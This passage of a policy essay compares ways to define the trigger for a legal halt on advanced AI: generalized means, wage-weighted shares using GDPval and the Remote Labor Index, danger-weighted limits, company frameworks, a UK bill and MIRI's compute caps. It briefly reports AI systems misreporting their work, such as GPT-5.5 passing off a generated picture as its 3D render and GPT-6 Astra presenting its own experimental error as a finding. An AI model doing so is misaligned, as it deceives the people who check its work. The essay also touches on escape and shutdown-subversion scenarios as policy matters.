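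He doesn't recommend any single exponent. He considers the minimum too sparse to be practical because it changes only when the weakest domain improves, and he calls the means at −0.5 and −1 "excessively punitive". His own measure is the average over every *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. It is less sensitive to the constant, and using one thousandth would give GPT-5 about 29. But it depends on the range of *p*, and averaging only from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 46. The 24 is roughly half of that because GPT-5's results for negative *p* are close to zero.

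Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with two hard reasoning tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the visual puzzles, two GPT-5 versions scored about 18 and 10 percent, nearer to the measure's 24 than to 58. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, GPT-4 scored about 6 percent, close to the measure's 7. This is weak evidence, because scores on different tests vary so widely that one can find a match for almost any total. In Fourati's data, GPT-5.1 scored 1 percent on one set of contest mathematics problems and 94 percent on another.

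He also tried the method on 17 ordinary benchmarks, where no score is zero and the constant plays no part. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of four models, with 67. Lower in the ranking, GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (40 against 42), mainly because of one test of finding things on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 percent and Claude 36.2. The geometric mean penalizes the weak result, as its supporters intend, but these scores are percentages of correct answers and don't show whether any of the models beat people.

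### Why other fields use the geometric mean

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income into one score for each country. UNDP used a plain average for the index's first twenty years, then switched to a geometric mean in its *Human Development Report 2010*. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same average, 0.70, as one with 0.7 in all three, but its geometric mean is only 0.62.

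UNDP's main reason was that an average treats the three dimensions as perfect substitutes, so a country can offset poor health with high income. It wanted poor performance in any dimension to show up directly in the index. It also argued that the geometric mean better accounts for the differences between dimensions that are hard to compare. According to UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 1 percent fall in the score for life expectancy has the same effect on the index as a 1 percent fall in the score for education or income.

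*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, an article on the economics site VoxEU, identifies the new mean as the 2010 change that most affected the trade-offs built into the index. It was also controversial. The economists Easterly and Freschi pointed out that scores had dropped for many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a defence of the index on the blog of New York University's Development Research Institute, replied that people should judge a method by its principles, whichever countries it favours. A critic answered on the same blog in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010). He agreed that perfect substitution had been dubious, but he found that, with the data held constant, the new mean alone lowered many African scores by a sizeable amount.

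UNDP also had to decide what counts as zero, and it justified its choices better than Fourati did, though its reasons can be disputed. Its minimum for life expectancy is 20 years, because a society in which people typically die before they can have children will die out. Its minimum for schooling is zero, because societies can survive without formal education. A drafter who wanted a geometric rule for AI would need a similarly justified zero, such as the score an untrained person gets by guessing.

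A government gains most under the new index by improving its country's weakest dimension, which is what UNDP wants, but a ban that used the same formula would give a developer a reason not to improve its system's weakest ability.

Computer scientists have a different argument, about consistency. In 1986 Fleming and Wallace studied how to average a computer's results on several test programs when each result is expressed as a ratio to a reference machine. They showed that the choice of reference machine can change how computers rank under the arithmetic mean, but never under the geometric mean.

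The example system's average score relative to professionals is 1.08, so it looks 8 percent better than they are. If the professionals' performance is instead divided by the system's in each domain, the average is 1.92, so the professionals look 92 percent better. These averages contradict each other, but the geometric means, 0.86 and 1.16, are reciprocals and so give the same result.

A geometric mean of ratios ranks systems in the same order whichever human comparator is used. That is a good reason to use it instead of a plain average, but it doesn't settle where to put a legal threshold. If the human comparator in one of ten domains becomes twice as good, every system's geometric mean falls by about 7 percent, and some systems may drop below 1.0.

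### A floor as the trigger for a halt

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that whether strengths may offset weaknesses depends on what the score is for. Offsetting may be acceptable in an index that only describes a system, but not where a use has a bottleneck or a red line. In his law firm example, a high score for quantitative work can't make up for citing a case that nobody can find.

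A floor rule suits the law firm because it keeps strengths from hiding a failure. It suits a ban less well, because a ban has to catch a dangerous ability even when the system is weak elsewhere, and a floor rule hides that ability completely. If the example system's score for cyber attack rose from 1.3 to 130, its minimum would stay at 0.1 and its harmonic mean would rise only from 0.52 to 0.54.

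A floor rule, which applies only once a system's weakest domains pass the threshold, would be the last to take effect. Morris and colleagues accept that systems with very uneven abilities could transform society through their strengths in certain areas long before any system reached a minimum level across domains. A developer could also deliberately keep a system below the threshold, for instance by releasing a model with no memory between sessions.

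That exemption could disappear quickly. Fourati simulated a successor to GPT-5, labelled "GPT-6?", by raising the memory storage score from 0 to 30 and leaving the other scores unchanged. By his formula, the average rises from 58 to 61, but the geometric mean rises from 16 to 55. Under a strict rule, a system can look far from the threshold until one upgrade takes it most of the way, giving regulators little warning. A floor rule would therefore need a clause on easily modified systems, like the one in Sanders and Casar's definition.

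The reply is that a halt on general AI should target generality. A trigger based on the highest score would have caught AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at an elite level and does nothing else. Morris and colleagues expect systems with weak abilities in some areas to affect society less, even if they are strong in others, because a large effect probably requires some minimum of memory or planning. They say a system with uneven abilities may need people to fill its gaps, which arguably makes a loss of human control less likely. They also think dangerous strengths become more likely as a system's weakest abilities improve, so tracking those abilities could give early warning even if the legal trigger were something else.

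This reply is stronger for loss of control than for misuse. A criminal who uses the example system to break into a network can do the planning and physical work himself, so the system's low scores in those areas don't protect anyone. Defenders of a floor can answer that separate limits should cover dangerously strong abilities, as the Sanders and Casar bill tries to do with its list of precursor characteristics. But with systems as uneven as the example, those limits would take effect first, and the "most domains" clause might never affect the outcome.

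## Weighting domains by economic value

Neither a count of domains nor a performance floor reflects how much work each domain covers. OpenAI's Charter instead sets its threshold at outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". It doesn't define "most", but the natural reading is a share of all work, weighted by what people pay for each kind.

Supporters of this reading can point out that pay already reflects a huge number of decisions about which work matters, made by employers and customers with their own money and recorded in official statistics. The measure also tracks AI's effect on society. A system that can do half of all paid work threatens half of what people earn from working, whereas one that passes half the categories in a list of mental abilities might affect very little outside a laboratory.

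Weighting domains by wages also keeps a type of work from gaining weight when it is split into smaller domains, because its pay is split too. If physical work accounts for 30 percent of pay, dividing it into five trades at 6 percent each leaves its total weight at 30 percent.

Readers of the Charter differ on how much it demands. Todd takes it to mean that you would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job, and early in 2026 he thought AI clearly hadn't reached that point. This is a much higher standard than "most work", because a system could meet the latter while people were still better at jobs that make up two-fifths of all pay. OpenAI seems to rely on the definition less than it did. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that give AGI less prominence than the 2018 Charter did.

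### How to calculate the share

The calculation starts with occupations. Official statistics give the number of workers in each one and their average pay, and multiplying the two gives the occupation's total pay. The next step is to divide each occupation into tasks and estimate how much working time each task takes. Testers then compare the AI system with people on every task. The share is the pay attached to the tasks the system passes, divided by all pay:

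share = Σₒ Nₒ Wₒ (Σₜ aₒₜ pₒₜ) / Σₒ Nₒ Wₒ

Here *N* is the number of workers in occupation *o*, *W* is their average pay, *a* is the fraction of their time spent on task *t*, and *p* is 1 if the system passes that task and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 accountants who earn $90,000 each and 2,000 care assistants who earn $35,000 each. The system matches the accountants on tasks that take up 60 percent of their time, and the care assistants only on record-keeping, which takes up 10 percent of theirs. These tasks account for $54 million of the accountants' $90 million in pay and $7 million of the care assistants' $70 million, or 38 percent of all pay. They account for only 27 percent of hours. The share of pay is higher because an accountant's hour counts for more than two and a half times as much as a care assistant's.

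The formula spreads each person's pay evenly over their working time, as if every hour were worth the same, which is doubtful. Hospitals pay surgeons mainly to operate, but the formula would count an hour of a surgeon's paperwork as much as an hour of surgery. If AI systems master the routine parts of well-paid jobs first, the share will overstate the value of what they can do. O\*NET, the usual source for lists of tasks, doesn't solve this because it rates how important and frequent each task is but doesn't record hours or divide pay among tasks.

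### Three attempts at measurement

The best-known tests of AI on paid work do not make this calculation. The broadest of them is GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how OpenAI built it. The company started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote for a possible client. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Expert graders compare the AI's work with a human professional's and either choose the better one or call a tie.

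By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60 percent of these comparisons and tied 14 percent. GPT-5.2, set to reason for longer, won 50 percent and tied 21 percent. Whether that second result exceeds half depends on the threshold's wording. It falls just short if the system must "outperform" humans, the Charter's word, because ties don't count. If the system only has to "match or exceed" them, the phrase in Sanders and Casar's summary, ties count and the figure is 71 percent.

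OpenAI used GDP to choose the occupations in GDPval, but not to weight them. Each occupation has 30 tasks, so one with a hundred thousand workers affects an unweighted win rate as much as one with three million.

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects in fields such as game development, architecture and video production. Freelancers had already done most of them for money. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average and cost $143,991 in total. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

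In October 2025 the best AI agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. The recorded prices also made it possible to calculate "dollars earned", which is very close to what a value-weighted rule needs. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the total, so weighting by value roughly halved its score. Weighting also changed the ranking lower down. Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 four, but GPT-5's were worth more, $1,180 against $858.

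Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8 percent in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its successor, Fable 5.2, and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe 2026). These scores are shares of the number of projects. The share of their dollar value may now be closer to the share of their number than it was in 2025, because the Center for AI Safety found that the newer models do no worse on projects that take people longer, and longer projects tend to cost more.

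Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests systems on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covers five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research, graded by the standards expected of colleagues. The leading systems in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models in November, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, and none met the employee standard.

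### Why the results are so far apart

GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the RLI, so differences between models can't be the main explanation for the gap. The two benchmarks cover very different work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which usually produce text or office documents. RLI tasks more often involve images, 3D models, video and sound, partly because evaluators had to be able to judge the results in a web viewer. GDPval also gives the system all the information it needs, while Epoch's tasks require it to find that information itself, as an employee would.

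Equipment accounts for some of the gap. Brand and Burnham report that the first RLI tests gave the AI one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours and supplying more than 30 professional applications and an AI critic that sent back poor drafts. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent therefore reflects more time, software and feedback as well as better models.

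The choice of grader can have as large an effect. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. Some failures are visible only to someone who opens the files in the right program. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its own malformed 3D model. Using human graders to test tasks from across the economy would be very expensive, but a regulator who used an automated judge like this one could overstate a system's share nearly threefold.

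Epoch's 65 percent is the share of criteria met, while the share of tasks finished is zero. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. That makes sense for studying what AI still can't do, but a share of economic value has to include the tasks AI has mastered. Otherwise it could stay near zero while AI took over more and more tasks.

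A similar problem affects APEX-Agents, a test with 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, on which the best score in February 2026 was 30 percent. Its developers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI models, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure what fraction of ordinary legal or banking work a system can do.

Whether AI does "most" work depends heavily on which tasks are sampled. The best systems score above half on GDPval, 41.3 percent and rising fast on the RLI, and at or near zero on Epoch's tests. Even the highest figure applies to only part of the economy. If work like GDPval's made up 40 percent of all pay, a system that matched professionals on 74 percent of it would have reached only about 30 percent of the total. The RLI leaves out physical work, work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), and teamwork (such as project management).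 Brand and Burnham expect high scores on these tests to mean that people delegate more and spend their time planning and checking, not that AI replaces whole jobs.

### The example system, weighted by value

The weights below are invented, like the scores, but they roughly follow the pattern one might expect, with little weight on specialised technical work and a lot on physical work.

| Domain | Score | Share of economic value |
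|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.6 | 2% |
| Software | 1.5 | 6% |
| Cyber attack | 1.3 | 2% |
| Factual knowledge | 1.8 | 10% |
| Writing | 1.1 | 8% |
| Scientific analysis | 1.2 | 7% |
| Persuasion | 1.1 | 10% |
| Learning on the job | 0.4 | 10% |
| Running long projects | 0.7 | 15% |
| Physical work | 0.1 | 30% |

The system still outperforms humans in seven of the ten domains, but those seven account for only 45 percent of the economic value, so it doesn't meet a "most economically valuable work" threshold. Its weighted average score is 0.79, down from 1.08 with equal weights, so it fails on that measure too.

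Moving six points of weight from physical work to software would reverse the result, and so would leaving out physical work. If engineers raised the system's score for long projects from 0.7 to 1.0, its share would rise from 45 to 60 percent.

Wage weights fit a list of tasks much better than a list of abilities, because employers pay people to do jobs and don't pay separately for each ability. To justify the table's 10 percent weight for learning on the job, a drafter would have to decide how much of a nurse's or a programmer's pay rewards that ability. GDPval and the RLI avoid this problem by testing whole pieces of work, which a system completes only if it has every ability the work requires.

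### Weights that move

The most serious problem for the rule is that AI changes prices. Suppose an economy has two sectors worth 50 each, and an AI system outperforms people in one of them. AI cuts that sector's prices by 90 percent, and its output doubles because people buy more at the lower price. The sector is now worth 50 × 0.1 × 2 = 10. The other is still worth 50, so the share of economic value in which the system outperforms people has fallen from 50 percent to 10/60, or 17 percent. This puts the system much further from the "most" threshold, even though its abilities have not declined.

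How far the share falls depends on how much more people buy. Output would have to grow tenfold to keep the share at half, and with fifteenfold growth the share would rise to 60 percent. Demand for software could conceivably grow that much, but demand for tax returns is unlikely to. The economist William Baumol described a related effect in the 1960s. As factories became more productive and wages rose, live music took up more of people's spending, because a string quartet still needed four players.

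The effect could exempt a very capable system from a ban. Suppose a successor to the example system beats people in all nine mental domains and fails only at physical work. At the original weights, it is ahead on 70 percent of economic value. If AI then causes the same 90 percent price cut and doubling of output in all nine domains, their combined value falls from 70 to 14, while physical work stays at 30. The system's share falls to 14/44, or 32 percent, so a ban on systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" would no longer cover it.

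A drafter can prevent this by fixing the weights at a base year, as statisticians do when they track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Mazeika and colleagues value each RLI project at what the freelancer charged for it, even if AI could later do it for less. They also track "autoflation", the percentage fall in the total cost of the projects when each is done by the cheapest acceptable method. High autoflation is a sign that AI is succeeding. If the weights followed current prices, the same fall would make AI seem less important.

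Fixed weights go out of date, and they miss occupations that appear after the base year. Mazeika and colleagues offer a partial answer. Electronic calculators replaced human calculators but could not do those workers' new jobs, because the machines had no general skills. A system that could do all of today's remote work probably would have such skills, so it could probably learn tomorrow's jobs too. They add that the system must not have overfitted, meaning that it does well on the test tasks without having learned the underlying work. That condition is hard to guarantee if developers know for years which basket of tasks a law uses.

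Choosing a base year still leaves open whose economy to measure. Morris and colleagues observe that the economic value of a task varies with place as well as time. A system that can do most paid work in a country where most people work in offices may be able to do much less than half in a country where most people farm or build, so parties to a treaty would need to agree on a common basket of tasks. Measures based on economic impact also lag behind what systems can do, which is a considerable drawback for a rule that should take effect before a dangerous system exists.

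### What pay leaves out

Parents don't earn a wage for raising their children, so wage weights give that work no value. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wants to treat care work as economically valuable and has proposed a "family benefit" that people could combine with part-time work. Statisticians can estimate the value of unpaid care from what a hired carer would charge. Including it would probably put AI systems further from the threshold, because much of the work is physical. If unpaid care added 30 points to the example economy and the system could do none of it, the system's share would drop from 45 percent to about 35.

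Leaving out crime and war hides a system's dangerous strengths rather than its weaknesses. Wage statistics don't include what criminals earn, and soldiers' pay doesn't measure the damage an army can do. In the example, cyber attack carries 2 percent of the weight. If the system became a hundred times better at it, its score would stay at 45 percent. A different system that could break into any network but do nothing else would score 2 percent.

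Some test developers have commercial reasons for not using GDP to choose domains. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose domains by share of GDP or from O\*NET, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks can't justify the price of a top model. Their test covers eleven domains where they expect the strongest models to matter most. They left out government and real estate and included cybersecurity, biology and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. They chose these domains with customers in mind, not bans, but their list gives far more weight to dangerous abilities than wages would. *JobBench* uses another criterion and tests the tasks that workers most want to hand over to AI. That is a sensible guide for designing products but has no obvious connection to danger.

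Like defenders of a floor, defenders of wage weights can leave hacking tools to separate limits. They can also argue that economic value directly tracks the danger of human disempowerment. Governments and companies depend on people's work, which gives ordinary people some power over them. Todd thinks an AI that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an expansion of the labour force than a tool, and could lead to human disempowerment. The wage-weighted share of domains where AI is better than humans is a reasonable measure of how close that is.

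Economic weighting is a poor measure of how close other dangers are. AI researchers earn a great deal, but there are so few of them that a system could replace them all and its share of economic value would hardly change. Todd puts AI that can automate AI research among the most important milestones because it could speed up all further progress. He thinks it could arrive before AI that can do most other jobs, and gives it about a 25 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

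## Weighting domains by the harm they make possible

In the wage-weighted table, cyber attack carried only 2 percent of the total. Most people who want a halt want it to prevent a catastrophe, so that weight makes little sense to them. They would weight each domain by the harm a system could do with it. Some drafters go further and drop the weighted total, so that a single dangerous ability is enough to trigger a halt.

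### Why a weighted total can miss a single danger

Suppose a drafter gives cyber attack 35 percent of the weight, scientific analysis 20 percent, persuasion and software 15 percent each, running long projects 10 percent, learning on the job 5 percent, and the other four domains none. These weights are illustrative, but they match common worries about hacking, weapons research and manipulation. The example system beats professionals in the four heaviest domains, so it passes on 85 percent of the weight, compared with 70 percent when every domain counts equally and 45 percent when domains are weighted by wages.

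A second invented system, a hacking specialist, scores 5.0 in cyber attack and 0.1 in every other domain. It beats humans only in cyber attack, which carries 35 percent of the weight, so a ban on systems that beat humans in "most" domains would not cover it, even if its hacking score rose to 500 and it could shut down a country's power grid.

Adjusting the weights doesn't fix this, because they add up to 100 percent and at most one domain can have more than half. A drafter who fears both hacking and engineered viruses therefore can't make each of them sufficient alone. Lowering the bar works better, but it can also include systems that are less dangerous. For persuasion to be enough alone, the bar would have to drop to 15 percent. A system that was good only at running long projects and learning on the job would then meet it too, though it might be no more than an office assistant.

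An "any one of" rule has no total. Each dangerous domain *i* gets its own limit *tᵢ*, and the halt starts when the system's score *sᵢ* reaches the limit in at least one of them:

max(sᵢ / tᵢ) ≥ 1

This is the generalized mean with *p* = +∞, applied only to dangerous domains and with a separate limit for each. If it covered every domain, a system could trigger a halt just by knowing a lot of facts.

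| Rule | Example system | Hacking specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead in more than half of the ten domains | 7 of 10, halt | 1 of 10, no halt |
| Ahead on more than half of the danger weight | 85%, halt | 35%, no halt |
| Any one of the six dangerous domains at 2.0 or more | highest is 1.5, no halt | highest is 5.0, halt |

The "any one of" rule reverses both verdicts only because of where the limit is set. With a limit of 1.0, it would halt the example system too. A professional's level is the obvious standard for whether AI matches people, but there is no reason an ability should become dangerous at exactly that level, so a drafter has to choose each limit by estimating harm.

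More limits also mean more false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a breach, and the errors are independent, four tests will produce at least one false alarm 19 percent of the time and ten tests 40 percent of the time. The rule can also miss a system that is just under every limit. A system that scored 1.9 in all six dangerous domains would breach no limit, although it could write its own hacking tools, trick staff into giving it passwords and keep an attack going for weeks.

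The right rule depends on how the harm would come about. For misuse, one strong ability may be enough, while a system acting against everyone's wishes would need several at once. A drafter could list the abilities each scenario requires and have the halt begin when a system has all the abilities for any one scenario. With limits of 1.0, the example system would trigger the halt under a misuse scenario that requires only cyber attack, but not under an escape scenario that also requires long projects and learning on the job, where it scores 0.7 and 0.4.

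### The companies' own limits

OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use "any one of" rules in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separately tracks abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a "high" and a "critical" level for each. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for several abilities, including help with weapons, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. Neither company adds the areas together, so a model's weakness in one can't cancel its strength in another.

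Under Anthropic's policy, too, doubt about a single ability can be enough to require stricter safeguards. In May 2025 the company applied them to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model could do this.

These policies mostly call for safeguards, such as better security or filters on the model's answers, and rarely for a halt. A false alarm is therefore less disruptive than it would be under a ban. The companies also write the limits themselves and can change them.

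### The UK bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, would put "any one of" rules into criminal law. More than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government does not think it is the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government may still take narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

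ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping. Section 3 of the published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law quotes an almost identical definition from the bill that Sobel introduced.

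This definition has no list of domains and no comparison with humans. A system could be bad at mathematics and writing and still qualify. Sobel explained the focus on state authorities in his speech to MPs, where he described superintelligent AI as "an entity in its own right" and compared it to a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

Since nobody should wait for such a system to exist, the draft also restricts what it calls precursor skills. Section 5 requires the government to list four:

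- **Cyber attack:** gaining unauthorised access to computer systems and networks.
- **Manipulation:** persuading or deceiving people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm.
- **Acquiring money:** getting enough funds, credit or revenue to pay for things like infrastructure and staff.
- **Developing dangerous technology:** designing, making or obtaining chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or other technology that could put the public at substantial risk.

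The system must be able to perform each skill "independently", meaning that any humans involved play a nominal role, only carry out the system's directions, or lack real control. A system that can break into a network only when a criminal plans the attack does not count as having that skill. The list is therefore aimed more at systems that act by themselves than at people who misuse them, and the example system's weakness at long projects could matter after all. It could probably carry out a short intrusion alone but not a campaign lasting months.

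Several sections apply to any single skill, without requiring a total across skills. Under section 7, a developer who deliberately sets out to make a "material improvement" in a precursor skill commits an offence punishable by up to life imprisonment. A company can be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Section 8 covers accidental improvements. If someone's work leads to a material improvement in one skill, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk of superintelligence, but the prosecution must still show that the person unreasonably disregarded that risk. Section 29 lets the government order a company to stop an activity if one skill is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, even if the company has broken no law. The order can last up to six months and may be renewed.

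Sections 7 and 8 apply to changes in ability, while section 29 applies to the level of ability. Under the draft's rules on precautions, an improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase. If courts read the offences the same way, a company that deliberately raised a system's hacking score from 0.1 to 0.3 could be breaking the law while the system was still far worse than a human hacker. A "most domains" threshold would not apply until much later, if at all.

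Another section makes it an offence to work intentionally on automating AI research, which had almost no weight under the wage-based rule.

Sobel supports a separate amendment that defines a superintelligence as any AI able, without human direction, to "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", as quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Read literally, the "and" requires all three abilities, so a system that could escape oversight and compromise national security but not upend international stability would not count.

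### MIRI's drafts and the computing limits

MIRI's proposals define superintelligence by an even greater harm. *Article II* of the model treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defines it as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This resembles the second condition in Sanders and Casar's bill, which concerns the disempowerment of humanity.

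No inspector could safely confirm that a system meets this definition, because a test in which the system succeeded would leave nobody to enforce the treaty. If the system failed the test, that wouldn't prove it lacked the ability. Definitions based on effects generally have this weakness, including section 3 of the UK bill, because the clearest proof that a system can neutralise the police is that it has done so.

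The reply is that the definition states the treaty's purpose, while other rules enforce it. Under the model treaty, the parties would assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission from its international agency is trying to build superintelligence. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the system can do.

The limits apply to computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full version of MIRI's proposal, would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* adds a ban on post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations. According to the *Summary*, signatories would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost roughly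 $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.

Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be low, at 10^24 operations, because nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous and the field has no reliable way to predict it. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once one exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of others. A test of abilities can't ensure this, because a system must be trained before it can be tested.

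The drawback is that the rule does not depend on what a system can do, so none of the example system's ten scores would affect whether its training was legal. Training it with 5 × 10^24 operations would be illegal, while training it with 9 × 10^23 could be legal with approval and monitoring. The limit is also low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit, although the agreement would let people keep using existing models.

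Computing limits also become weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the 10^24 limit three years from now would be as capable as one trained with 27 times as much computing today. This is why the agreement would also restrict research on AI algorithms, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is controversial and normally a bad idea. The agreement would let its technical body test new models and revise the limits, so measurements of ability would still affect the rule indirectly.

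### Skills that are useful as well as dangerous

A program that finds security flaws helps both people who want to exploit them and people who want to fix them, so a limit on hacking ability would also take a tool away from defenders. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) adds that finding flaws protects key services only if people can identify the affected systems and deploy fixes. Where they can't, the same ability mostly helps attackers.

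Some of the UK draft's other skills are even harder to separate from ordinary work. An AI system that runs a profitable online shop by itself has some ability to acquire money. The section on dangerous technology includes vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm", which describes almost any car. It covers only technologies that pose a substantial risk to public safety or national security, but the courts would have to decide how much this limit excludes. A developer who deliberately improves one of these skills can't offer the benefits as a defence.

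The draft also requires precautions against improvements in ordinary abilities that would carry over into precursor skills. Much of hacking is programming, for example, but programming is also one of the most valuable uses of AI. Read broadly, this requirement could restrict nearly all general progress. But the precautions must be proportionate, and the government would have to explain why they restrict no more than the danger requires.

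Another response is to remove the dangerous ability and keep the rest. The Office of Senator Sanders's summary of the American bill describes an agency that would supervise the removal of abilities such as conducting unauthorised cyber attacks or subverting shutdown commands. This gives up less than halting the whole system, and it seems the better choice when the dangerous ability is isolated from the others. But if hacking uses the same knowledge as programming, removing one will probably damage the other.

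MIRI's agreement would allow research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, but restrict research that makes general systems more capable. A system's breadth therefore still matters, even though the definition of superintelligence concerns only the harm that AI could do.

### Dangers that nobody listed

A danger that nobody has thought of gets a weight of zero, and an "any one of" rule has no limit for it either. For example, the illustrative weights leave out mathematics, but a system might use mathematical ability to find a way to break widely used encryption.

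The UK draft lets the government add skills to the list with Parliament's approval. This helps with dangers that become visible gradually, but not with one that first appears in a finished system. Section 3 does better in principle because it covers any route to neutralising state authorities, but confirmation comes late. Computing limits avoid both problems because they don't depend on knowing which ability will be dangerous.

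There is also an argument for going back to measuring breadth, because dangerous skills draw on ordinary ones. A hacker, for example, needs to read documentation, write programs and plan. As a system's general level rises, it will probably gain dangerous abilities that nobody trained or thought to test for. Morris and colleagues argue similarly, treating a rising floor as a sign that new dangerous strengths are more likely. The correlation between AI abilities and training computation, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, also supports this argument.

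If this is right, a measure across many ordinary domains can give early warning of dangers missing from the list. But the correlation is a tendency across models, and a single model can be far better at one thing than at others. A developer can also train a single ability on purpose, as the makers of AlphaGo did with Go. A rising general level is therefore a good reason to look for new dangers, but a low level is a much weaker reason to assume there are none, since the hacking specialist would also have a very low level.

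### Disagreement about which harms matter

The danger weights depend on a threat model, an account of who would cause harm and how. The illustrative weights suit someone who fears misuse. Someone mainly afraid of losing control of AI might put 30 percent on running long projects, 25 on learning on the job, 15 each on cyber attack and software, 10 on persuasion and 5 on scientific analysis. The example system would then pass in domains with 45 percent of the weight instead of 85, so a "most" rule would no longer cover it.

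Governments have not settled these questions. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's rules for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to decide which risks to accept, with accountability to Parliament and advice from researchers. A treaty could not rely on one country's answer, and governments with different enemies will probably disagree about which abilities are most dangerous.

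Supporters of danger weights can reply that every list of domains involves judgments about importance, and that people can at least inspect theirs. The UK draft would require the government to publish the threat models behind its precautions, along with its evidence, and to review them at least every six months. But the four precursor skills would be written into law without that procedure.

A rule that applies when a system passes any one of several limits makes it easier to handle disagreement over which dangers matter most. In a weighted total, giving one danger more weight means giving others less, so a government worried about hacking would have to bargain with one worried about engineered viruses. With separate limits, each government can add one for the danger it fears most. The list may grow long, though, and each new limit raises the chance of a false alarm.

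## The view that no neutral total exists

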